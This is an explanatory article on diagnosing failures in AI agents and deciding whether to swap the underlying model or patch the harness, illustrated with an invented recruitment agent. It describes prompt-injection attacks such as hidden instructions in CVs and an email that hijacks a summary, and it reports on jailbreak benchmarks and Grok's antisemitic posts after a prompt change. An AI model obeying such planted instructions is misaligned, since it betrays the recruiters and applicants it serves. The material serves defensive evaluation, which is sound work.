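# When to replace an AI agent's underlying model instead of patching the agent

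## The parts of an AI agent and the ways to fix one

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps, acting on other software to do so. The model only turns text into text. It computes how likely each word fragment is to come next, given the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It cannot open a mailbox or save a file, so the program around it does that. People use agents to write software, answer customers, search through documents and sort job applications.

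Some agents repeatedly fail in the same way, such as by following instructions from people who aren't authorized to give them or by treating equally qualified applicants differently. The agent's operator can change the program around the model or replace the model. Changing the program is usually quicker, but the fault may be in the model, which stays the same.

### The model and the harness

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) splits an agent into a model, *m*, and a set of processing components, *f*. The components are ordinary software: an input processor, a stopping condition, a processing function and a response processor.

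An example shows them at work. Imagine an employer with an agent that reads applicants' CVs and emails and ranks the applicants for a human recruiter. (The employer, the agent and every number given for them are invented.) The employer has no model of its own. It pays a provider and reaches the provider's model through an API, a connection over which its software sends text and gets text back. One run goes like this:

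1. The input processor puts together the job description, the employer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of the available tools. The result is the context, the text that the model will work from.
2. The model receives the context and produces an output. This may be a piece of text or a tool call, for instance a request to open the next CV.
3. The stopping condition checks whether the output marks the end of the job, or whether the run has reached its maximum number of steps.
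4. If neither is so, the processing function opens the CV, adds its text to the context and goes back to step 2.
5. Once the run stops, the response processor turns the last output into a ranked list on the recruiter's screen.

In this scheme the model keeps nothing between calls, so the software sends it the whole history each time. This makes faults easier to study, because an engineer can save the context from the step where a ranking went wrong and send it again, either to the same model or to another one. Running the same tests in the same surroundings with a different model is called a swap test. Sending everything together also means a CV can do damage, because the applicant's text ends up in the same context as the employer's instructions and a language model has no built-in way of telling them apart.

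Everything in an agent except the model is usually called the harness, including the system prompt, tools, permissions, retrieved documents, filters and code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "harness" and "scaffold" as the same thing, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the prompt and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. The broader sense is more useful to the employer, which controls both the scaffolding and the loop. Anthropic also points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the harness together. The United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* adds that a strong model can do badly on long tasks in a poor harness and a modest one can do well in a good harness, so a bad result from an agent is not yet evidence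 against its model.

Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. System-level safeguards are rules and classifiers (small programs that label text as acceptable or not) placed around the model. The employer's own filters and its limits on what the agent may do belong to *f*.

A provider's classifiers sit outside the weights, but the customer cannot call the model without them, so Bazinska and colleagues count them as part of *m*. This is the right place to draw the line for someone choosing a model, because the customer loses those classifiers when it leaves the provider. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its safeguard tests on American models with their system-level safeguards on, as the public gets them. It tested the Chinese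 models without any, because a company that downloads those models and hosts them itself gets none unless it adds them. The comparison reflects what a buyer would get, but it does not show which weights are more robust.

### How training makes a model

Training has two main stages. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the first, pretraining, in which the model processes trillions of word fragments and predicts each next one, and training adjusts its weights slightly after every error. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. If asked to summarise a CV in three lines, it may add another instruction instead of writing the summary.

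Post-training makes the pretrained model usable for an employer. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model instructions paired with good responses. Preference tuning then uses people's rankings of rival answers to make the preferred kind more likely. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a further method in which a program judges the answers, for example by running a test on code the model has written. Developers also teach refusal by writing attacks and training the model to resist them. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this practice useful but imperfect, since attackers keep finding new attacks. Social bias can enter during pretraining or post-training.

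People use the phrase "base model" in two senses. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to test language models for reasoning, uses it for a model that has had only pretraining. Barolo does the same when describing training, but elsewhere calls GPT-5, which has had a great deal of post-training, the "base GPT model" under ChatGPT. OpenAI, in its list of model retirements, likewise writes of the "underlying base models" of its customers' fine-tuned versions. An engineer who proposes to "change the base model" of an agent almost always means the finished model that the agent calls. "Pretrained model" is a clearer term for the first sense, and "underlying model" for the second. The underlying model is the trained model as the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to use) receives it, with any classifiers the provider has attached.

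### Jailbreaks, hijacking and bias

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something it was trained or instructed to refuse. For example, if a garden centre tells its chatbot to talk only about plants, a customer who gets it to write a limerick about football has jailbroken it.

In agent hijacking, someone other than the user puts instructions into material the agent reads, and these divert the agent from its task. For example, a manager asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, one message tells AI assistants to finish with the word "pineapple", and the summary does. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also calls this "indirect prompt injection", and reports that leading models differ sharply in how many attacks succeed against them. Both jailbreaks and hijacking are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share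 of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim.

Bazinska and colleagues describe such weaknesses as "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched", because the ability to follow instructions in plain language is also what makes the model useful. This is a reason to doubt that a patch will remove the weakness or that a new model will be free of it.

Social bias is a difference in how a model treats groups of people when nothing relevant to the task differs. The standard way to find it is with counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs identical except for a trait such as a job applicant's apparent sex or race. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real job postings, where the two candidates differ only in whether their name sounds Black or White.

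Richer versions are closer to real CVs but harder to interpret. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,484 public résumés male and female identities, kept the work history, education and skills the same, and asked five models to estimate a salary. GPT-4o-mini, acting as an ordinary recruiter, estimated $899 more on average for the male version. All five models favoured the male version, by 0.98% to 2.82% depending on the model and its role. But the versions also differed in their adjectives, such as "technical" for the man and "understanding" for the woman. When the researchers held those words constant in 300 of the résumés, the name, title and pronouns alone still raised the man's estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four acting as a senior expert. Bias also doesn't always favour men. One earlier study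 that Keita and colleagues review found that a GPT model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones.

Cognitive bias is a systematic slip in judgement that need not involve social groups. A model that compares two identical recipes and prefers whichever comes first shows position bias. Another example is the decoy effect, in which adding a third option, plainly worse than one of the original two, makes that one look better. Keita and colleagues cite a study that found this effect in a model playing a recruiter, and found that gender amplified it. Cognitive bias can easily be mistaken for social bias. For example, if the women's CVs always come second, a model that prefers the first CV will seem to prefer men. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and order preferences were about as large as the demographic effects under study.

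### The recruitment agent's two complaints

The invented employer advertises 40 vacancies a year and gets about 200 applications for each. It receives two complaints after its agent has been running for some months.

A recruiter finds that some CVs contain text, invisible on the printed page, that gives instructions to AI systems. These instructions sometimes change the agent's ranking of applicants. This is agent hijacking, because the recruiter is the user and the applicant is an outsider whose document the agent reads.

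The other complaint comes from a rejected applicant who compared notes with a friend. They are equally qualified, but their names suggest different backgrounds and the agent ranked them far apart.

Both are plausible. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden injected text in about 1% of 196,682 real résumés. More than 90% of it was professional content, such as lists of skills, with no instruction to the machine. At most about one résumé in a thousand therefore contained an instruction, so the employer's recruiter may be looking at a rare event and missing a more common one. The text also doesn't need to contain an instruction to work. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that self-promotional text with no new qualifications reliably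 raised a candidate's rank when the candidates were similar and few of them tried it. When candidates varied in quality, it worked less well on average, but occasionally put a weaker candidate above a stronger one.

On the second complaint, *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that models do not reliably abstain when candidates are equally qualified, and that they select demographic groups at different rates. A ranking agent has to put someone first, so a candidate's name could break the tie.

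### The repairs, from the prompt to withdrawal

The employer has seven possible repairs, listed here by how deep into the agent they reach.

| Repair | What it can change | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The standing instructions in every context | The deployer |
| Input and output filters | Which text reaches the model and which text leaves it | The deployer; the provider, for its own filters |
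| Tool permissions | What the agent is able to do, whatever the model outputs | The deployer |
| Fine-tuning or editing the weights | The model's own tendencies | The provider; anyone who hosts the weights; some API customers |
| Return to an earlier version | The whole model, back to one the deployer already knows | The deployer, while that version is still on offer |
| Another model | The whole model | The deployer |
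| Withdrawal | Whether the agent does the task at all | The deployer |

A patch changes part of the harness, such as the prompt, the filters or the permissions, and leaves the model's weights as they are. A new system prompt might tell the model to ignore instructions inside CVs and to disregard names. This makes the model more likely to comply but doesn't guarantee it, because the model still computes its answer from the whole context. A filter could remove names before the model sees them, although memberships and languages would still hint at a person's background. Zhang and colleagues built detectors for hidden text, which the recruitment company hireEZ now uses. One of them compares what a person would see on the page with what software extracts from the file. A fair test of any patch against attacks uses held-out attacks, which the team keeps back while writing the patch and uses only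 for testing.

Permissions constrain an agent more firmly than any other patch. An agent with no tool for sending email cannot send one, even if a CV contains instructions to do so. But permissions do little for this employer, because both complaints concern the ranking, which is what the agent is there to produce. The employer could require a recruiter to approve every rejection before it goes out, which would limit the harm but not improve the ranking.

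Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, and editing alters selected weights directly. Both can fix faults that a prompt cannot, but they can also disrupt other behavior. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that models fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. API customers usually have no access to the weights. Some providers have sold fine-tuning as a service, but OpenAI closed its self-serve version to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs, even from active customers, after 6 January 2027. Microsoft is one exception, offering existing customers further training of two older models, gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini, on its cloud (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft blog post).

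An employer that wants full control can host an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, and retrain it freely. The employer also takes over guarding the model, and CAISI warns that whoever hosts such a model can bypass its built-in safeguards.

Going back to an earlier version makes sense if the fault began with an update and the earlier version is still available. OpenAI has set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5 and o3. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance reasons require less, though its list shows only three months for GPT-4.1. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions. API customers will therefore eventually have to change models even if nothing is wrong, and repairs that rely on an older or fine-tuned model will stop working when that model is shut down.

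Switching models replaces everything the old model learned in training, including the parts that worked. The new model may do better on average but no longer reliably handle some cases that the old one did. These are called item-level regressions, and the employer will find them only by looking at individual cases. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models before they switch. According to Anthropic, teams that have a set of tests can upgrade in days, while teams without one face weeks of testing.

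Withdrawing the agent is the only repair that works without a diagnosis. It stops the agent's errors but returns the CVs to people, who also make errors. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications to real employers, in which distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

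## Reproducing the failure and ruling out other causes

Several faults outside the model look just like a bad model. An employer that switches models because of one of them pays for the change without fixing the fault. Before deciding whether the model is to blame, the employer should record exactly what ran, reproduce the failure, and then remove parts of the harness one at a time.

### The configuration record

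A model's name is not enough to identify what produced an answer. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that companies hosting the same open-weight model choose their own precision, safety filters and context limits, and that the service can vary over time. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) therefore treat each combination of provider, model, precision, sampling method and region as a separate product in *Token Arena*. The employer should save the following at the time of the failure, because some of it is impossible to recover later.

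| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model version | The full identifier, with its date if it has one, and the time of the request |
| Host | The company whose servers ran the model, the region, and any intermediary that passed the request on |
| Numerical precision | How many bits the host uses for each weight; fewer bits make a smaller, cheaper copy that may behave differently |
| Chat template | The markers that show the model where each speaker's text begins and ends |
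| Sampling settings | The temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each word fragment), the length limit and the reasoning effort |
| System prompt | The full text as the software sent it |
| Retrieved documents | The full text of every CV, email or other document in the context |
| Filters and tools | Their versions, and any notice that a filter acted |

A customer of a closed model can't always tell whether the model itself caused a failure. *compar:IA* (2026) says the operators of the French government's site for comparing language models cannot verify whether a closed model's reply comes from the model alone or also from routing and processing around it. This matters most for refusals. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of models on cybersecurity tasks, provider filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals by closed models. A provider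 can change a filter without changing the model's weights, so the customer should note whether the filter or the model stopped a request whenever the response reveals it.

### How many replays are enough

Replaying a saved context once proves little, because the same context can produce different answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open-weight models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, with different temperatures and random seeds. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the responses were not all classified the same way (as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token, the classification still varied for 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes this to tiny differences in the chips' arithmetic and to inconsistent grading. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters,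 so the rates may differ for larger ones.

Larsen recommends one to ten samples per request, depending on the temperature. That is enough to find a model's usual verdict, but too few to find a rare failure. In one of Larsen's examples, the model refused ten times out of 20, partly complied seven times and fully complied three times. Its most common verdict was refusal, but someone worried about security would care about the ten times it partly or fully complied.

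If a failure has probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A team that sees no failures in 300 runs therefore cannot rule out a true rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence. This upper limit is about 3/*n*, so after 30 runs without a failure the true rate could still be about 10%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 such runs. The invented employer receives about 8,000 applications a year, so a 1% failure rate would affect about 80 people.

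The runs also have to be independent. Replaying one CV 300 times at temperature zero provides little more information than running it once. Even at a higher temperature, the replays show only how the agent treats that CV. To learn how it treats applicants in general, the employer needs 300 different CVs that resemble the ones it receives.

The same formula gives the number of clean runs needed before concluding that a failure is gone. A failure that occurs in 20% of runs has a 33% chance of not appearing in five consecutive runs, and it takes 14 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. For a failure that occurs in 2% of runs, it takes 149.

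### Removing parts one at a time

Once the engineer knows how often the failure occurs, the next step is ablation, which means removing one part of the harness and replaying the context, then restoring that part before removing the next. The harness can make a large difference. Epoch AI, a research group, found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11 points, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

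Suppose the employer's agent wrongly promotes a CV with a hidden instruction in 40 of 200 replays (these numbers are invented). Removing the retrieved notes on past hires doesn't change the number of failures. Removing a line of the system prompt that tells the agent to take account of any notes from the applicant reduces it to 12. That line explains most of the failures, but the cause of the remaining 12 is still unknown.

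In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, complained that the model had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. From 26 March, once a session had been idle for more than an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after that. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. None of this affected the API, so sending the same job directly to the model through the API is a quick first test of whether the product is causing the failure.

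At first, Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the complaints. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and the length instruction passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the instruction's effect only when it removed prompt lines one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic also says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Removing parts one at a time can mislead, because two parts may be harmful only together, or either may be enough to cause the failure alone. Starting from the bare model and adding the parts back can catch such cases.

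An employer may find problems in its own logs that a provider's tests miss. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds from the public one, while a user, Stella Laurenzo, found from 6,852 of her own session files that the agent had begun doing less research before editing code.

### Six causes that look like a bad model

| Cause | Sign | Test that settles it |
|---|---|---|
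| An instruction in the system prompt | The failure began after an edit to the prompt | Remove lines and replay |
| The deployer's own fine-tuning | The fine-tuned version refuses less, even on subjects outside its training | Run the same tests on the model as it was before fine-tuning |
| A wrong chat template | Answers leave the subject or don't stop where they should | Compare the text sent with the developer's published format, correct it and replay |
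| A compressed or badly configured copy | Answers break off, or are worse than the developer's own service gives | Send the same contexts to a reference copy |
| A silent change by the provider | The failure began on a day when the deployer changed nothing | Rerun saved contexts whose earlier results are on file |
| A faulty automatic grader | Two graders disagree, or the "failures" look harmless to a reader | Have a person label a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts |

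### Grok's instructions in July 2025

The best-known failure in which a prompt was a direct cause involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI's first response was to remove posts and block hate speech before Grok could post it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

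xAI's later account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, blames an update to the code upstream of the chatbot. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the update brought a set of old instructions back into use, and it stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations and narrowed the cause to three lines. One told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. By xAI's account, these lines made Grok put engagement above its core values and reinforce whatever views were already in the thread, including hate speech. xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

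The timing and the ablations are good evidence that the prompt caused the posts. But xAI also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The ablations can't establish that, because they can only show that this model misbehaved with the three lines and stopped without them. Another model might have refused to praise Hitler even with the same lines.

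Musk himself pointed to the model. In a 12 July post reproduced by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably played a role. Czopek noted that xAI had added another instruction over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That instruction is not one of the three lines that xAI named. A prompt can be a cause of the failure, and worth fixing the same day, even if the model is also part of the problem.

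A buyer can investigate failures itself. The AI safety team at the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for the US government, tried to reproduce the failures in Grok 3 and Grok 4 and find their root cause before the agency approved Grok 4, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025). Such tests should include the system prompt, since Grok 4 did far better with one than without in attack tests reported in CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake*.

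### Damage from the deployer's own fine-tuning

A deployer that has fine-tuned its model may have unintentionally weakened the model's refusals. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on harmless material such as maths, computer code and legal text. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused less than before when results were averaged across seven tests. Training on maths lowered the average refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points. Training on code lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another, so the subject of the training data is a poor guide to how much refusals will weaken.

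Even the mild result for maths may not hold for other training runs, because *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that two models became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on maths problems. Seth and colleagues also ran each combination only once. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five similar copies with different random seeds and found that their results overlapped so much that a single copy could have led to a different conclusion. The deployer should therefore test the exact copy it uses.

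In a case close to hiring, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general safety tests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on adversarial prompts about fair lending, the share of answers that cited traits such as sex or religion as reasons rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, which general tests would have missed. The percentages all fit a set of just 24 prompts, so they are rough. Still, two-thirds of the fair-lending answers were already faulty before the fine-tuning, so undoing it would have restored a model that still discriminated. Testing the earlier model shows how much of a fault the fine-tuning added.

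### Wrong templates and altered copies

Chat templates matter mainly to organisations that host a model themselves, since a provider's API normally applies the right one. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) used five popular models and had to format the conversation differently for most of them. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model that comes with no chat template configured. Software that applies one automatically therefore uses the wrong format, and the model's answers can go completely off topic.

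Compression is harder to spot because the answers may still read well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of six small models and different levels of compression. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ and GPTQ, two common methods that store each weight in about four bits. The 8-bit copies changed by at most 2.6 points. The largest models had about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may tolerate compression better.

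*compar:IA* warns that hosts don't always say when they have compressed a model. Gao and colleagues tested 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Six served 8-bit or "turbo" versions, which averaged 5.5 points lower on one maths test and 9 points lower on another, but quick general-knowledge tests showed no gap.

Other faults at the host can do more damage than compression. The Decoder reports that when Epoch AI tested the open-weight model GLM-4.6 on the same science questions through 15 hosts, the model scored about 80% on some hosts and below 40% on others. Some hosts cut answers short, set lower length limits than they advertised or rejected requests, and Epoch AI counted the resulting errors as wrong answers. If an agent ranks only half the applicants, one of these faults may be the cause.

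The employer can check a host by comparing its outputs with those of a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) did this for five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts at temperature zero. A close match is good evidence that the host serves what it advertises. A gap may come from heavy compression, but also from a different chat template or tokenizer (the software that splits text into fragments).

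### How CAISI checked its own setup

The same faults could have spoiled CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. To avoid them, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, with the temperature, length, reasoning and system prompt settings that the developer, Z.ai, recommends. It used an 8-bit copy because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, GPQA-Diamond (science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition).

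A wrong template, truncated answers or harmful compression would probably have lowered those scores. Prompt wording also made a difference on CAISI's mathematics tests, where GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai that sets the answer format. But a match can only be approximate. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and when Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, its scores ranged from 74% to 80% without a statistically significant difference.

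CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's own API or other hosts may give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Hosts can add their own filters, which would hardly affect a maths score but could change what the service refuses. Kadadekar's results show that a copy can keep its quality and lose its refusals, so the matching science and maths scores in CAISI's check don't prove that the safeguards are intact. A published safety score would have made a better check, but Z.ai had published none for safeguards or agent security. An employer that uses an outside host should therefore also send its own failing contexts to the developer's service and compare the results.

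### Silent changes and faulty graders

A provider can change a model's weights, safety rules or servers without changing the model's name. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite Anthropic's account of bugs in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. In their own trial, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance could also explain the difference.

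They recommend logging the model identifier and the time with every test. The employer could also replay a fixed set of saved contexts every week, often enough to learn how much the results normally vary. It needs that history to judge whether a suspicious week is unusual. It can later use the same set to test new versions.

The measurement may also be at fault. Many teams use another language model to grade outputs, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such graders with 6,642 human labels on answers to harmful requests, most of them jailbreak attempts. The graders' accuracy often fell to near chance, and they counted many harmless answers as successful attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found the opposite error. A human annotator marked 494 of the 618 answers as breaches, while the automatic labels marked only 402. Neither study gives an error rate for ordinary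 outputs, because both samples consist largely of hard cases. The first contains only answers that an earlier automatic grader had marked as harmful, and the second favours answers on which the grader wavered or abstained. But since graders can err in either direction, no standard correction applies, and the employer has to check its own sample of both passes and failures.

To test the effect of the hidden instructions, the employer can have the agent rank the same applicants twice, once with the hidden text in the CV and once without. Ordinary code can then compare that applicant's two positions, so the employer doesn't need a language-model grader. The employer should first have the agent rank the applicants without the hidden text many times, to see how far the applicant moves by chance.

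## Swapping the model to see whether the failure follows it

Removing parts of the harness, as xAI did in its tests on Grok, shows how much each part contributes to a failure, but only for the model tested. A swap test shows whether another model fails in the same way. The most informative swap test uses at least two models and two harnesses, and runs every model in every harness on the same inputs.

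### The crossed test and its arithmetic

The employer needs four sets of runs. Model 1 is the one it uses now, and model 2 is a possible replacement. Harness A is the present agent. Harness B could be a stripped-down version, with a short system prompt and only the tool that opens CVs. The rest of the configuration stays the same. Each combination gives a failure rate, written here as *r*(1,A), *r*(1,B), *r*(2,A) and *r*(2,B). Three numbers describe the result:

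- The model effect is the gap between the models, averaged over the harnesses: ½ [(*r*(1,A) − *r*(2,A)) + (*r*(1,B) − *r*(2,B))].
- The harness effect is the gap between the harnesses, averaged over the models: ½ [(*r*(1,B) − *r*(1,A)) + (*r*(2,B) − *r*(2,A))].
- The interaction is the difference between the two models' harness gaps: (*r*(1,B) − *r*(1,A)) − (*r*(2,B) − *r*(2,A)). If it is zero, changing the harness moves both models' failure rates by the same number of percentage points.

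Suppose the employer prepares 200 different test CVs with hidden instructions, runs each once in every combination, and counts how often the agent wrongly promotes the applicant. These results are invented:

| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 24% | 30% |
| Model 2 | 4% | 7% |

Model 1 does worse than model 2 by 20 points in harness A and 23 in harness B, for an average model effect of 21.5 points. The harnesses differ by 6 points with model 1 and 3 with model 2, for an average harness effect of 4.5 points, and the interaction is 3 points. The failure occurs with model 1 in both harnesses, so the employer has good reason to look for another model.

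Now suppose the results, also invented, had been these:

| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 24% | 3% |
| Model 2 | 22% | 4% |

The model effect is half a point, and the harness effect is 19.5 points, with harness A performing worse. Replacing the model would lower the failure rate from 24% to 22%, while repairing the harness could lower it to about 3%. If the employer had tested only harness A, it would have seen failure rates of 24% and 22% and could not have told whether the harness was causing the failure or both models shared a weakness.

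With 200 CVs in each combination, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way for the model and harness effects, and about 10 points for the interaction. So in the first example, the model effect is real, but the harness effect and the interaction could both be zero. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the other two effects takes four times as many runs, because its margin is twice as wide. Using the same CVs in every combination usually narrows all three margins, because an unusually effective CV then raises every rate instead of just one.

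The design also works for the complaint about applicants' names. Each cell then holds the average difference in rank between the two versions of a counterfactual pair. The employer should look at all four differences, because a bias towards one group in harness A and towards the other in harness B can average to zero. Developers can use the same kind of swap in training, combining different pretrained models with different tuning data, to see where a bias came from.

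### When the better model depends on the harness

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a real crossed test. Reflection, an American developer, ran 11 models in its own harness with and without a short policy in the prompt. The policy tells the agent to treat text from tools as data and never as instructions. On one of its two tests, Reflection planted an attack in 949 runs for each model and setting. These are the hijacking rates for four of the models:

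| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% |

GPT-OSS-120B does better than Inkling 1T by about 11 points without the policy, but worse by about 4 points with it. The order also reverses on Reflection's other test, where the rates for GPT-OSS and Inkling are 38.6% and 45.4% without the policy and 11.6% and 4.6% with it. A company that replaced Inkling with GPT-OSS because of the undefended results, and added the policy later, would end up with the worse model. The average model effect on the first test is 3.4 points, which doesn't match the difference between the models either with or without the policy. When the interaction is this large, the four rates are more useful than the averages.

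Reflection used a single fixed attack, so the policy might help much less against attackers who adapt to it. This makes the size of the improvement uncertain, but the reversal still shows why one harness is not always enough.

A crossed test should also record whether the agent completes its ordinary tasks. In the same data, Nemotron 3 Ultra had a hijacking rate of only 1.2% without the policy, but it completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks on that test and 21.7% on the other. Reflection notes that the hijacking rate was low partly because the model sometimes took no action.

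Anthropic published a similar comparison when it released Claude Opus 4.5. It tested four Claude models in its browser extension against an adaptive automated attacker that got 100 attempts in each environment. Each model ran without the extension's safeguards, with the original safeguards, and with improved ones.

| Model | Model alone | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
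| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 lowers the failure rate by 5.8 points when the models run alone, but by only half a point with the improved safeguards in the harness. On average, changing the model lowers the rate by about 3 points and adding the safeguards lowers it by about 9. The interaction is 5.3 points, mostly because Opus 4.5 had fewer failures to remove. The safeguards cut the rate by similar proportions for both models, 86% for Sonnet and 83% for Opus. A good harness leaves less for a new model to improve, so the employer should make any easy repairs to its harness before measuring what a swap would gain.

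### The b3 benchmark

Building several complete agents for each candidate model takes a lot of work. Bazinska and colleagues avoid this with "threat snapshots," which freeze an agent at the moment an attack reaches the model. Each snapshot consists of the saved context, the place where the attack is inserted, and a rule for scoring the output. The software calls the model once and scores its output without running the rest of the agent.

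Their benchmark, b3, uses ten invented agents, including a travel planner, a legal assistant and a code reviewer. One is much like the recruitment agent. It reads a document about a company and recommends whether to invest. The attacker controls the document and wants a favourable recommendation.

Each agent comes at three levels of defence, which makes 30 snapshots:

- L1 has a system prompt with few security instructions.
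- L2 has a more detailed system prompt and, where relevant, more harmless material in the context.
- L3 adds a judge to L1. The judge is the same model that is under test.

The attacks came from a game in which 947 people tried to break the agents. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers resubmitted the successful attacks to all seven models used in the game, ranked the attacks by average score, and kept the best seven for each agent and level. That left 210 attacks, about 0.1% of the total. Attack strength makes a large difference to the result, as these 210 scored 0.56 on average, while the weaker attacks that the team released publicly scored 0.18.

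The team then tested 34 models. Each agent's 21 attacks ran against all three of its levels, five times each, which comes to 3,150 scored outputs per model. Every output gets a score *s* between 0 (the attack achieved nothing) and 1 (it fully succeeded). The vulnerability score of a model *m* is the plain average:

*V*(*m*) = (1/30) Σ over snapshots (1/21) Σ over attacks (1/5) Σ over runs *s*

A lower score is better. The score differs slightly from an attack success rate because an output can earn part of a point, for example by revealing half of a secret prompt. To get a 95% interval, the team repeatedly resamples the five scores for each attack and recalculates *V*. The interval therefore covers the randomness in a model's answers but not the choice of attacks or agents, so two models with clearly separate intervals could still swap ranks on a different set.

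Bazinska and colleagues also checked how much their ranking of models changed with different scenarios and attacks. They used a language model to adapt attacks to ten new scenarios, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the original, where 1 means an identical order. When they had those attacks adapted back to the original scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57. The quality of the attacks affected the ranking more than the choice of scenarios did.

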